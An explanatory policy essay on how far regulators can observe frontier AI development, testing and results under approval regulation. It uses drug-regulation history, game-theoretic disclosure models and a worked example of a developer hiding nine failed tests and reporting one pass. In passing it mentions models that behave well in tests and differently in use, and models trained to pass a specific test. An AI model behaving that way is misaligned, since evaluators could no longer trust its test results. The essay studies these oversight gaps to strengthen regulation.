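# Observability of experiments in AI development: what regulators can and cannot see

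## Approval regulation and what it assumes a regulator can see

Approval regulation requires a firm to test a product and lets it proceed, usually to sale, only if a regulator agrees after seeing the results. Medicines are the best-known case. In the United States, a company cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed its trials and approved it. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs in a similar way. Since 2023, researchers, politicians and some heads of AI companies have argued for regulating frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, in the same way. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed blueprint for such a regime, names the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic as supporters of the idea.

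Approval regulation assumes that the regulator knows a product is under development, that the firm tested it, and what the tests found. This assumption is easy to overlook with drugs. A product's observability is how far a regulator can know these things. AI development happens on computers inside private companies, so it is much less obvious that an official would know any of them.

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of drug regulation at the FDA, set out the assumption in a January 2024 draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. He and Carson Ezell revised the argument in *An FDA for AI?* that October.

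### Testing joined to a veto

Under Carpenter and Ezell's definition of approval regulation, the regulator requires a firm to run tests before it takes a further step, such as releasing a product. The regulator then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may proceed fully, partly or not at all. Carpenter's earlier draft covered only marketing. The later, broader wording matters for AI because it covers approval before a company trains a model or uses it in-house, as well as before it sells access.

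A regulator's power to veto a product is an ordinary entry barrier if no testing is required. For example, governments make people pay fees or fill in forms before they trade, and the official who approves the form may learn very little about the product. Governments also commonly require testing without holding a veto. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of certain powerful models to report test results, but they did not need official approval to release a model. Some rules, including European ones, require companies to give their reasons for deploying a model in a written report, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes, but still leave the decision to the company.

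Registration rules (who is building what) and disclosure rules (what a firm has found) therefore provide parts of approval regulation, but not all of it. Liability has less in common with approval, because a court case starts from a harm that has already happened, and the court can make a firm pay for it even if no official saw a test. A regulator has to decide on approval before any harm occurs, so it can rely only on the evidence available at that point.

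Joining the two parts also changes how firms behave. A regulator usually sets a higher bar for release than the firm would set for itself, so the firm tests more than it otherwise would. It also follows the regulator's methods, because those produce the results that count towards approval. Drug companies have a further reason to comply. Patents make their newest products the most profitable, so even a rich company will soon need the same agency to approve its next drug. Fines are a weaker incentive, because a rich technology firm can budget for them. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) draws on the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's argument that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. If she is right, approval regulation creates part of the evidence it needs, so a lack of good evidence beforehand is not a decisive objection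 to it.

### What a drug regulator learns at each step

Carpenter and Ezell describe the drug process in roughly the following order.

The firm first tests the molecule on animals. Before the firm can begin trials on people in the United States, the drug must have Investigational New Drug status. From then on, the FDA has a record of the molecule and of the sponsor, the firm that answers for it. The sponsor prepares and submits the paperwork, but need not be the firm that discovered the drug.

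Trials on people come next. Phase I tests for basic toxicity in people without the disease, and Phases II and III test safety and effectiveness in patients. The regulator follows these trials and their results on about the same schedule as the firm, though with less precision. A sponsor may hold some Phase III records that the regulator never gets. Hospitals host the trials, public bodies fund some of them, and outside scientists and statisticians help design, register and analyse them, so a firm could keep a trial secret only if everyone involved stayed silent.

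After the trials, the firm submits a new drug application, a dossier that combines the trial data with other material such as manufacturing data. How much the regulator learns from the dossier depends on what the rules require it to include. European regulators long accepted summaries of experimental data, while American regulators wanted fuller reporting. The Europeans later moved towards the American practice.

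The regulator learns nothing new from making the approval decision, but the firm handed over all the earlier information to obtain it. Most of the regime's cost also comes from the experiments done before the decision, and very little from the agency's deliberation.

Once the drug is on sale, the regulator can order more studies, inspect factories, collect reports of harm to patients and search health databases. It can change the label or take the drug off the market. Carpenter and Ezell concede that firms often finish their promised studies late or never, so the regulator sees less clearly at this stage.

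### The three objects of observation

Carpenter's draft lists seven conditions that make approval regulation possible. The regulator can identify the product and the firms. The possible harms are mostly known, and statisticians can assign probabilities to them. The regulator can observe that a product is being developed, that experiments are being run, and what the results are. The industry has few enough firms to supervise, and the professions and institutions around it help. The published paper lists six conditions, leaving out the observability of results.

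Carpenter and Ezell think it is hard to hide the development of a new drug because patients want insurers to pay, insurers pay only for listed products from recognised providers, and drug enforcement agencies pursue unauthorised production. They allow for exceptions, such as nutritional supplements and home-grown cannabis. Dams and nuclear reactors are even harder to build outside the rules. But an insurer's list reveals drugs that are on sale, and little about molecules that a company studied and dropped. Both texts grant that regulators and the public see much less of the products that fail. Drug regulators can tolerate this because a failed molecule on a shelf poses little danger.

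The authors call the fact of testing "highly observable" for drugs because trials involve registration, hospitals and outside experts. The mathematical models of approval they draw on assume that testing is perfectly observable and that the regulator even knows what each test cost. They stress that the visibility of drug trials is partly a product of institutions, including the regulator itself, which together require trials to go on record.

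The two versions differ in their conditions about results. The draft's condition is that an industry has agreed rules for observing the results of experiments, adding them up and turning them into numbers that support a statistical decision. The closest condition in the published paper concerns "testing methods to identify and measure risk". Both use liver damage as their example. Doctors know what it is and how to measure it, and trials include enough patients to draw statistical conclusions.

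Neither version quite separates whether a result reaches the regulator from whether the result means anything, although in practice one can be true without the other. A regulator needs better access if results do not reach it, but inspection powers cannot supply the better science it needs if the results it receives are meaningless.

### The same three things inside an AI company

In AI, development mostly means a training run, which is one continuous computation that produces a model or substantially changes it. During the run, thousands of specialised chips adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until it handles its training data well. Researchers measure this work, called compute, in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Frontier runs need large data centres and a lot of electricity and money. *Certified Safe* put the cost of the most capable models at over $100 million each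 in 2024, compared with $600,000 for the largest run of 2017.

A regulator's best hope of noticing an unreported training run is its size. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that cloud providers might detect a large run, or that someone might track its spending and energy use. Several laws and proposals also use a compute threshold, a number of operations above which the rules apply. Under the *Certified Safe* scheme, a developer would need a "Training Authorization" before starting a run above the threshold. To get one, it would have to give the regulator details of the model, a timetable, estimates of how the model's abilities would grow, and proof of agreed safety and security measures. The regulator and the developer would draw up the release requirements during monitored training, and the developer would then run experiments to show that the model met each one.

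Compute is a poorer guide to changes made after the main training run. A developer or customer can fine-tune a model, which means training it a little further on extra data, or add software that lets it use tools and carry out longer tasks. Either can change what the model can do, with a small fraction of the compute used to train it originally. Carpenter and Ezell treat this mainly as a problem of definition, since it is unclear when a modified model becomes a new product. Such changes are also harder for regulators to see, because using less compute leaves less for an outsider to notice.

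In AI, the testing a regulator would need to know about is internal evaluation, in which a developer tests its own model's abilities or behaviour. This might be a set of questions about dangerous biology, or red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Such a test needs no patients or hospital, so a small team with access to the model can run it, repeat it with different settings and tell nobody. A test or training run that the regulator doesn't know about is a hidden experiment, and AI leaves far more room for these than medicine does. Carpenter and Ezell add that detailed records of internal testing might not exist, so even a cooperative firm might have none to hand over.

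The paper compares this with banking. American regulators observe hundreds if not thousands of indicators for each bank every quarter, including what it spends on outside lawyers, and government agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. This kind of regulation makes a firm set up a compliance department, whose staff spend their days describing the business in a form officials can read. The paper found no comparable level of oversight of AI developers in 2024.

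Results, finally, are the scores, transcripts and analyses that evaluations produce. A developer has commercial reasons to keep some of them private, and it can report selectively by withholding unfavorable ones. Interpreting results is harder than obtaining them. The test questions may have appeared in the model's training data, or the model may have learned to behave well in tests and differently in use. Red teaming, like bank stress tests, tests for dangers that someone has already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell point out that supervisors ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis but did not test for a large enough fall in house prices.

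An unapproved drug does little while it sits in a warehouse, but an unreleased AI model can write code, run experiments or give advice as soon as it works. Somebody could also steal it. A company can use a model inside the firm before public release, or without releasing it at all, which is called internal deployment. A regulator that checked models only at the point of sale would miss this use. *Certified Safe* puts unsanctioned deployment, including internal deployment, first among the challenges to its own scheme.

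That is one reason to require approval earlier. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) has developers make a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough to release, before development starts. But the earlier approval is required, the less the regulator can rely on customers, insurers or the market to reveal that a developer has bypassed it.

### Four ways of deciding without knowing

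A diagram in *An FDA for AI?* first shows a regulator that sees the laboratory and every test, then four cases in which something is missing.

- **Some tests unseen.** The regulator knows the laboratory but sees only part of the testing. If a company runs ten evaluations and submits seven, the regulator decides on a file that the company has edited.
- **A modified model unseen.** The regulator makes an informed decision about the original, and someone then changes it. The approval still stands, for a model that people may no longer be using.
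- **A laboratory never seen.** No application arrives, so the veto never comes into play. This could be a small domestic developer, or one abroad whose models cross borders anyway.
- **All tests seen but uninformative.** The file is complete and the decision can still be wrong, because the tests missed the dangerous behaviour.

The diagram leaves out a case that the European drug dossiers suggest, in which a regulator knows that a test took place but receives only the firm's summary of it. That regulator is better off than one that does not know about the experiment, but it cannot check the firm's reading of the data.

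These four cases are not equally likely. When Carpenter and Ezell wrote, the companies that originated the leading models were well known, and the cost of training kept their number small. For such companies, an invisible laboratory is unlikely, while unseen tests and unseen modifications are much more realistic concerns. An invisible laboratory becomes more plausible if better algorithms make capable models cheap to train, a possibility Carpenter and Ezell take seriously. Uninformative tests are a problem for everyone, and the only one of the four problems that full access would not reduce.

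### What the regulator sees and what the public sees

A regulator can know much more than the public, as recent American policy shows. President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026) directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models. It also directs them to design a voluntary framework for pre-release access, under which developers could give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Section 3(c) states that nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

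On paper, then, this is not approval regulation, since it has neither required tests nor a veto, but practice looked different within weeks. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts that on 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration reportedly cleared a broad release. The Center, a liberal think tank, calls this licensing in all but name, as does the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a different political direction. The administration has kept to its own description. In September, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*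 (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

The critics have a good case that something like a veto existed that summer. It is harder to settle whether this was approval regulation in Carpenter and Ezell's sense, because outsiders cannot tell whether officials demanded tests and based their decisions on the results. The administration finalised its testing framework in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not establish even which models it covered. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) complained in July that no one knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough.

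A government may know much more than it publishes, so thin public documentation is weak evidence that officials know little. A developer can also publish a long report on its model and leave the regulator knowing no more than any other reader.

### What Carpenter and Ezell conclude

Neither text argues that approval regulation for AI cannot work. Both treat whether the conditions hold as an empirical question, and both say that their list of difficulties is no "impossibility result". Both hold that the conditions may not exist yet, but that policy or changes in the industry could create them. High training costs might keep the number of developers small. Officials could also start with a plain registration rule and learn something about evasion from it. Carpenter suggests that they treat the violations they catch as close to the minimum of what is really occurring, and set policy accordingly.

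The FDA's history supports some patience. Under the 1906 drug law, the federal government could inspect medicines and remove them from the market, but it could not block new ones. *Certified Safe* recounts how, in 1937, a company cleared a liquid antibacterial drug for sale after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The drug contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than a hundred people died. The following year Congress required evidence of safety before sale, and in 1962 it required proof of effectiveness. But this progress took more than half a century, and *Certified Safe* acknowledges that the worst harms from AI might leave no chance to learn from them.

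They name two obstacles as the greatest. One is enforcing the rules on testing, development and deployment, which includes the problem of hidden runs and hidden tests. The other, "perhaps most important", is that AI evaluation has no well-established indicators of catastrophic risk and nothing like the large samples and well-defined harms of drug trials. If they are right, a regulator that could see everything in every laboratory would still lack the fairly good idea of what a bad result looks like that the FDA has had for decades.

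## Formal models of hidden and visible experiments

Carpenter and Ezell drew on mathematical models in which the regulator sees every test. Such a model is a small game whose author specifies what each player knows, wants and can do, then works out how they would act if each reasoned correctly about the other. Learning how much AI developers really hide requires audits of their reports, but researchers can use a game to work out what a regulator loses when a developer can hide things. The loss depends heavily on what a test costs and on whether officials know how many times the developer ran it.

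### When every test is public

Carpenter and Ting's *A Theory of Approval Regulation* (2004), a version of which they published in 2007, describes a game between a firm and a regulator. Neither player knows how good the product is, but the firm has the better guess. It is as if the firm had already watched n trials and counted the successes, while the regulator knows only that the count was either m or one fewer. In each period the firm can run an experiment, apply for approval or drop the product. It can run at most two experiments, each of which succeeds or fails, and the regulator sees every result.

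If the firm applies, the regulator approves or rejects. If the regulator approves, the firm gets a payoff equal to the product's quality, x, and the regulator gets x minus a standard, k. The regulator therefore wants to approve only if it expects a quality of at least k. The firm also bears the costs of testing and applying.

Let n be 10, m be 4 and k be 0.41. A firm with the stronger product expects a quality of 4/10, and one with the weaker product expects 3/10. One successful experiment raises the stronger product's expected quality to 5/11, or 0.45, which is above k, but raises the weaker product's only to 4/11, or 0.36, which is below it. But both firms now have the same public record. If the regulator approves everyone with one success, weaker firms apply too and, unless stronger firms are common, bring the average quality of applicants below k. If it rejects everyone, it also rejects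 products that are good enough to approve. In the equilibrium Carpenter and Ting concentrate on, the regulator approves these applications only some of the time, and just enough weaker firms apply to keep the average at exactly k. The regulator therefore approves some weaker products and rejects some stronger ones despite having seen every experiment, because it can't see what the firm knew beforehand.

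The firms with the best products test least, since they can apply after one success. Continuing after a failure may also signal a good product. If testing and applying cost enough, a firm with the weaker product quits after one failure, so officials who see a failure and then a success can infer that the firm had private reasons for confidence. This is why small firms, for whom tests are relatively expensive, do better than large ones in late applications, while large firms do better in early ones. Officials can infer this confidence only if the failure is on the record, because a firm that could hide it would look like one that succeeded the first time.

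Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2009) used the same game in *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* to derive that a stricter regulator makes a firm test more. Customers also benefit from the extra information and buy more of the product, even if approval hardly improves its average quality. The paper assumes that experiments are "observable, unbiased and non-anticipable", and a firm that shows only its successes violates the first two conditions.

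In Henry and Ottaviani's *Research and the Approval Process* (2019), a firm can test its product for as long as it is willing to pay for each additional moment of testing. Evidence arrives as a noisy stream that drifts upwards if the product is good and downwards if it is bad. The firm gets the same fixed sum from approval in both cases, whereas the evaluator gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one. If the evaluator gains 1 from a good product and loses 4 from a bad one, it breaks even on approval when it believes the product is 80% likely to be good, because 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4. Both players prefer an earlier decision.

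Testing then continues as long as the shared belief stays between two thresholds. At the lower one, s, the firm gives up. At the upper one, S, the evaluator approves. Where these lie depends on the rules:

- If the firm may apply only once and the evaluator can't ask for more research, the firm stops as soon as belief reaches the evaluator's break-even point, 80% in the example.
- If the evaluator can refuse and wait for more evidence, it holds out for more than 80%, since the firm is paying. The firm, facing a longer and costlier road, gives up sooner on doubtful products.
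- If the evaluator can commit to a standard in advance, it picks one between the other two. The more lenient standard keeps the firm testing for longer, and both sides do better than when the evaluator can't commit.

Henry and Ottaviani match these arrangements to the 1938 American drug law and its 1962 amendments. They find that commitment to a standard gives perfect decisions if testing is free and delay does no harm. Once testing is expensive enough, society does better under the first arrangement, because a demanding evaluator makes firms abandon too many good products.

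Even when every result is public, the firm decides when to stop testing. Suppose testing were free and instant, the product were initially as likely to be good as bad, and the firm could apply only once. The firm would test until the evaluator's confidence that the product was good reached either 80% or zero. All the good products and one in four of the bad ones would reach 80%. That confidence would be justified, but the evaluator would gain nothing on average from the testing, because at 80% approving is no better than refusing. Observability therefore protects a regulator from being misled about the evidence, but it doesn't guarantee that there is enough evidence.

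Henry and Ottaviani note in a footnote that their results would be the same even if the firm saw the findings privately, provided it could prove them to the evaluator and the evaluator knew how long the research had lasted. An official who knows that a firm tested for a year can treat any months without reported results as bad news.

The 2019 article leaves misrepresentation for future work, but an earlier version, Henry and Ottaviani's 2014 draft of *Research and the Approval Process*, covers it. In the draft, the firm can hide enough bad results to support a better report than the truth, but if the product turns out to be bad, the firm faces an expected fine that grows with the size of the lie. The firm always exaggerates when the official standard is stricter than it would like, but the regulator knows the firm's incentives, so it can calculate the exaggeration and infer the truth. A limited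 fine combined with a suitably raised standard can serve the regulator better than a fine so large that nobody lies. The threat of a fine makes doubtful products less attractive to firms, which in this version spend too long testing them, at a cost the regulator shares.

This reassuring result holds only under strong assumptions. The regulator must know the firm's costs, its profits and the chance that a court will catch it. The harm must also leave the courts functioning and the firm able to pay.

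### What silence reveals

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published the classic argument for why a firm might not benefit from hiding results, in separate papers in 1981. Suppose a regulator knows that a firm ran a test with a score between 0 and 100, with every score equally likely. The firm can withhold the score but can't forge it. If the regulator assumed that silent firms had an average score of 50, every firm above 50 would disclose its score. The silent firms would then average 25, so those above 25 would disclose too. This continues until only a firm with a score of zero has no reason to disclose. Economists call this unravelling, and *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure* (Wu, 2022) identifies conditions under which it occurs in a more general setting.

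In 1985 the accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed that a firm can hide a bad result if the regulator isn't sure the firm has any result, because a silent firm might have nothing to report. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and there is a 50% chance that the firm ran the test. Firms that ran it then hide any score below about 41, which is also the score the regulator expects of a silent firm. About 29% of the silent firms are hiding a result.

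The cutoff is the score at which a firm is indifferent between disclosing its result and staying silent. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the probability of a test is p, the cutoff is (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p. Firms hide scores below 0.24 when p = 0.9 and below 0.09 when p = 0.99. A regulator that is almost certain a test took place will therefore see most results, but it will miss the worst ones, which it most needs for safety regulation.

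Firms that can hide test results can also choose their tests with that in mind. *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure* (Shishkin 2023) models a firm that designs its own test. The test yields evidence only some of the time, and the firm can hide a result by claiming that the test produced no evidence. If the test yields evidence rarely enough, the firm chooses a pass/fail test over a more detailed one. Regulators who receive many passes with no further detail therefore have some reason to ask who chose the format.

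### One pass from ten tries

In Dye's model, the firm either has a result or doesn't. But a developer whose test takes few resources can run it repeatedly and report the best result.

Suppose half of all models are safe. A safe model passes a certain test 90% of the time and an unsafe one passes 10% of the time, with each repetition independent of the last. The regulator sees a pass. If the developer ran the test once and would have reported either result, the probability that the model is safe is

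(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.45 / 0.50 = 90%.

Now suppose that the developer runs the test ten times in private and shows one pass if it gets any. A safe model is almost certain to produce one. An unsafe model fails all ten times with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so it produces at least one pass about 65% of the time. The probability that the model is safe is now

(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.65) = 0.5 / 0.825 = about 61%.

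The result the regulator sees is identical in both cases. Here is how its value falls as the number of hidden tries grows:

| Hidden tries | Chance a safe model gets a pass | Chance an unsafe model gets a pass | Confidence in safety after one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| 2 | 99% | 19% | 84% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 41% | 71% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 65% | 61% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 88% | 53% |

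With enough tries the pass is worthless, and the regulator is back at the 50% it started with.

If the regulator sees all ten results, each pass multiplies the odds of safety by 9 (0.9 divided by 0.1) and each failure divides them by 9. One pass and nine failures leave odds of 1 to 9⁸, or about one in 43 million. The same ten tests can leave a regulator 61% confident of safety or practically certain of danger, depending on what it sees. If it doesn't know about the other nine tests and takes the pass at face value, it will be 90% confident of safety.

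A stricter pass mark helps until developers run more hidden tries. Suppose the stricter test passes only 1% of unsafe models and 70% of safe ones. A pass picked from ten hidden tries now gives the regulator about 91% confidence that the model is safe, close to the original 90%. But if the developer runs the test a hundred times, that confidence falls to 61% again. The stricter test also fails 30% of safe models whose developers honestly run it once, compared with 10% under the old test.

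The regulator could instead ask for more passes. An unsafe model gets five or more passes in ten tries only 0.16% of the time, so five passes in at most ten tries would make the regulator 99.8% confident that the model is safe. If the developer can secretly make fifty tries, an unsafe model gets at least five passes 57% of the time, and confidence drops to about 64%. Both remedies work only if the regulator knows the number of tries.

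A full log solves the problem however many tests were run. In this example, a reliable count would be enough, for the reason Henry and Ottaviani give in their footnote. If officials know there were ten tests and the developer shows one pass, they can assume the other nine were failures. The developer must not be able to leave tests out of the log, which is the aim of work on tamper-resistant records.

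The pass/fail format makes this problem worse. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2018) shows that selection can make evidence more accurate when the reader expects it and the results are numerical scores with normally distributed noise. The best of ten such scores is too high by about 1.5 standard deviations on average, but its standard deviation is only about 0.6 times that of a single score. A regulator can subtract the average excess and get a better estimate than one honest test would have given, but only if it knows that the score is the best of ten.

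### How the cost of testing limits repetition

*Strategic Private Experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Schulte, 2014) models a firm that runs tests in private, one after another, and hides any results it doesn't like. The decision maker knows this. In the model, the firm can still persuade the decision maker by showing enough favourable results, as long as each test is precise enough.

The 90/10 test shows why the cost of testing matters. A safe model needs about 1.1 tries for each pass, and an unsafe one needs ten. Suppose approval is worth as much to the developer as 50 tests cost, and the regulator requires six passes. A developer that knows its model is unsafe expects to pay for 60 tests, so it doesn't start. A developer with a safe model pays for about seven. A developer that is unsure will learn from its first few results whether its model is likely to be safe. Six passes are therefore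 good evidence even though the regulator doesn't know how many failures the developer discarded, because getting them with an unsafe model would be expected to cost more than approval is worth.

If the test were a thousand times cheaper, the regulator would, by the same reasoning, need to require just over 5,000 passes. The safe developer could still afford them, but the regulator would have to be able to receive and check that many. If it will look at only a handful, a developer with a valuable enough product can always keep testing until it gets that handful of passes.

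Henry (2009), in *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results*, finds that a firm is worse off when the regulator can't see how much research it did. In equilibrium the firm discloses everything, but it has to do more research than it otherwise would to dispel the suspicion that it is hiding something. Since the extra research can benefit society, a law that forces firms to disclose can make society worse off. Henry also identifies cases in which firms do withhold evidence, and the argument for such a law is stronger in those cases.

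### When hidden testing does no harm

In several models, a regulator can do better by seeing less, for much the same reason in each: a firm under observation may choose not to look for bad news. *Bayesian persuasion with private experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Loerke, 2017) models a firm that can design each experiment. In this model, private testing gives the decision maker better information than public testing and makes persuasion less likely to succeed, because a decision maker who knows that the firm can hide failures demands stronger proof.

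*Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) gives the clearest account of when secrecy helps. A company has a product on the market and can test it free of charge until a deadline, when a regulator decides whether to withdraw it. Both want dangerous products withdrawn, but the regulator requires a higher probability of safety than the company does to keep a product on the market. At any moment, a test may prove the product safe or dangerous. Proof comes faster for safe products, so the longer the company tests without finding any, the less likely it seems that the product is safe. When testing is hidden, the company can show the regulator either its complete testing record or nothing.

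Suppose 80% of products are safe. By the deadline, testing proves 80% of the safe products safe and half of the dangerous ones dangerous. The regulator requires at least 70% confidence that a product is safe, while the company accepts 30%. If there is no proof either way by the deadline, confidence falls to about 62%, so the regulator withdraws a product the company would rather keep.

When the regulator can observe testing, the company therefore stops once confidence in the product's safety has fallen to 70%, about 59% of the way to the deadline. About 13% of all products are then dangerous and still on sale. When testing is hidden, the company continues until the deadline because it can withhold inconclusive results. If it finds proof of danger, it reports it, since even by its own standard the product should be withdrawn. Otherwise the regulator receives no results, estimates that the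 product is 89% likely to be safe, and leaves it on the market. Only 10% of all products are then dangerous and still on sale, and no safe product is withdrawn.

Hidden testing no longer benefits the regulator if the company's standard is closer to its own. If the company's standard were 60%, it would test until the deadline even when observed, to catch dangerous products. Observation then does the regulator no harm, while secrecy lets the company keep products on sale that the regulator would have withdrawn. Herresthal shows more generally that when the regulator initially favours keeping the product, hidden testing leaves it better off if its conflict with the company is large and worse off if the conflict is small. If the regulator is sceptical enough to treat silence as grounds for refusal, the company discloses everything and hidden testing does no harm.

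Herresthal notes that the model also fits the approval of new products, and a regulator of dangerous technology ought to be sceptical. That would be reassuring if companies had to disclose everything or nothing, as Herresthal's model assumes, but the developer in the ten-tries example discloses one favourable result and withholds nine bad ones. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017), in *Persuasion Bias in Science: Can Economics Help?*, model researchers who can report outcomes selectively, and find in a simple example that this leaves the evaluator worse off when accepting a bad result would do enough harm. Their case is more relevant to the approval of AI models, since a mistaken approval could do great harm and a report can easily include some tests and omit others.

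The worry about discouraging tests still has some merit, because a rule that makes every result count against the developer gives it a reason to run fewer tests. But an approval regulator, unlike the regulator in Herresthal's model, can require the tests. A company that must finish a specified set of tests before it may apply can't avoid bad news by stopping early.

### How people read selected evidence

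These results all assume a regulator that reasons correctly about what it isn't shown. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Degan, Li and Xie, 2019), a paper for the Montreal research centre CIRANO, tested that assumption in a laboratory. Participants played either a researcher who wanted approval or an evaluator who decided whether to give it. According to Cotton's (2017) discussion of the paper, the researcher drew one piece of evidence and then either reported it or drew a second piece to report instead. The evaluator saw only the report. This game roughly matches the two-tries row of the table.

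In theory, a researcher should report a good first draw and replace a bad one, and the evaluator should discount good reports accordingly. The researchers behaved as predicted. The evaluators departed significantly from the theory, although their decisions mostly shifted in the predicted direction when the game's conditions changed.

In theory, being able to replace a bad draw should sometimes hurt the researcher. With the earlier numbers, a regulator that requires 85% confidence would approve after one honest pass, but it should refuse everyone if any pass could be the best of ten, so developers with safe models lose too. In the laboratory, however, researchers always gained from the option, probably because evaluators gave selected evidence too much credit, at least in the situations where they should have refused it. As the theory predicts, evaluators did better with the manipulation than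 without it when they started out neutral or leaning towards approval, and worse when they leaned against.

A newer experiment gives the theory more support. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) had senders choose which verifiable evidence to show from a larger pool, and separated the effect of choosing evidence from that of simply concealing it. Behaviour matched the main qualitative predictions. People seem to understand that someone selected the evidence they see. Whether they adjust for this by the right amount is a separate question, and the gap between 90% and 61% concerns only that question. Professional reviewers may do better than laboratory participants, but even a reviewer who is good at statistics can't calculate the right discount without knowing whether there were two tries or twenty.

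### What the models leave out for AI

The largest omission in these models is that the product never changes. A drug is still the same molecule after it fails a trial, but an AI developer whose model fails a test can train it a little more and test it again. If the model passes on the tenth try, the developer may have made it safer, or the model may have learned to pass this test and little else. A log showing nine failures followed by a pass is consistent with both explanations. To tell them apart, the regulator would have to know what the developer changed between tests, and would probably want a test that the developer had never used.

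Repetitions of an AI test may also be far from independent. If an unsafe model passes because the questions miss its particular danger, it will pass every time. In the extreme case where a given model always gets the same result, confidence after a pass stays at 90% even with ten hidden tries, but ten visible passes provide no more evidence than one. Developers can regain extra chances to pass by varying the wording of the questions, the settings or the tools the model can use, and each variation looks like a legitimate experiment.

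In Felgenhauer and Schulte's model, the protection comes from the fact that a cheat has to pay for many tests. An automated evaluation can cost very little compared with the commercial value of releasing a frontier model, so the protection is weak for tests of this kind. It is stronger for studies that need human experts over weeks or months, so a regulator that can't see what happens inside a laboratory has a reason to give those studies more weight.

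The arithmetic also treats the 90% and 10% as known. Measuring them would require running the test on models already known to be safe or unsafe, and no such collection exists for catastrophic risks. A regulator with a perfect log would therefore know how many times a model had passed, but not how much each pass should change its confidence that the model is safe.

In both Carpenter and Ting's game and Henry and Ottaviani's, a rejected or abandoned product is worth nothing to the firm and harms nobody. An AI developer can go on using a rejected AI model inside the company, so it loses less from a rejection than the games assume. In these games, a firm that never applies has given up its product. Neither game includes a firm that uses its product without applying, or one the regulator does not yet know exists.

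## Records from drugs, chemicals, cars and banks

Most regulators see more than what a firm chooses to show them but less than every test it runs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ought to see nearly every test of a new drug, because companies have needed its permission to sell new drugs since 1938. Researchers and auditors have checked several times how close it comes.

### What the FDA knew about antidepressants

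To get a drug approved, a company must report all its Phase II and Phase III trials to the FDA, including the failures. The agency publishes its reviews of approved drugs, so outsiders can compare what the regulator knew with what doctors could read in journals. The psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues made this comparison for 12 antidepressants in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008).

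The FDA had 74 trials on file and considered 38 of them positive. Journals published 37 of those. Of the 36 trials with negative or questionable results, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a way that, in the researchers' opinion, made the results look positive, and three were published as negative or questionable. A doctor who read every published paper would have counted 48 positive trials out of 51, or 94%, while the FDA considered only 51% of the trials on file positive. The published data also made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full data did. The researchers could not determine whether companies had withheld the unpublished trials or journals had rejected them.

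*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the analysis for four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and seven of the 15 negative ones (47%). For the older drugs, the figure for negative trials was 11% by the update's slightly different count. Trial registration became a requirement in 2005, and a 2007 law made sponsors report results. These rules probably helped, but the newer trials were also about three times as large, and four drugs are a small sample.

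The case of vilazodone, one of the four drugs, resembles that of the developer who shows one pass from ten tries. Anyone searching the journals would have found two trials, both successful. The FDA knew of five more, all failures. Suppose a worthless drug has a 2.5% chance of beating a placebo in any one trial, which is the usual standard. It would succeed in two trials out of two about once in 1,600 attempts, but in at least two out of seven about once in 83. Two successes by chance were therefore about 19 times more likely than they appeared from the journals. The FDA approved vilazodone knowing about the failures, and it may have been right to, since half of the 30 trials of these approved drugs failed.

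The regulator saw far more than the public did because companies could not get approval without submitting their failed trials. But both studies treat the FDA's files as the complete list of trials, so neither could have found a trial that a company had hidden from the agency too.

### Knowing that a result is missing

Sponsors of many trials must post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register, within a year of finishing. In April 2026 the FDA reported that 29.6% of trials that were very likely covered by this rule and past their deadline had no results there. It had written to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials, asking them to comply voluntarily. The law firm King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026) points out that the agency didn't say what period it had examined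 or give separate figures for drugs and medical devices, so the 29.6% can't show whether compliance is improving.

It also doesn't measure gaps in the FDA's own knowledge, because a sponsor can skip the public register and still submit the same trial in an application. It is more useful as an example of what registration makes possible. The agency could count the missing results and write to the people responsible only because they had registered the trials.

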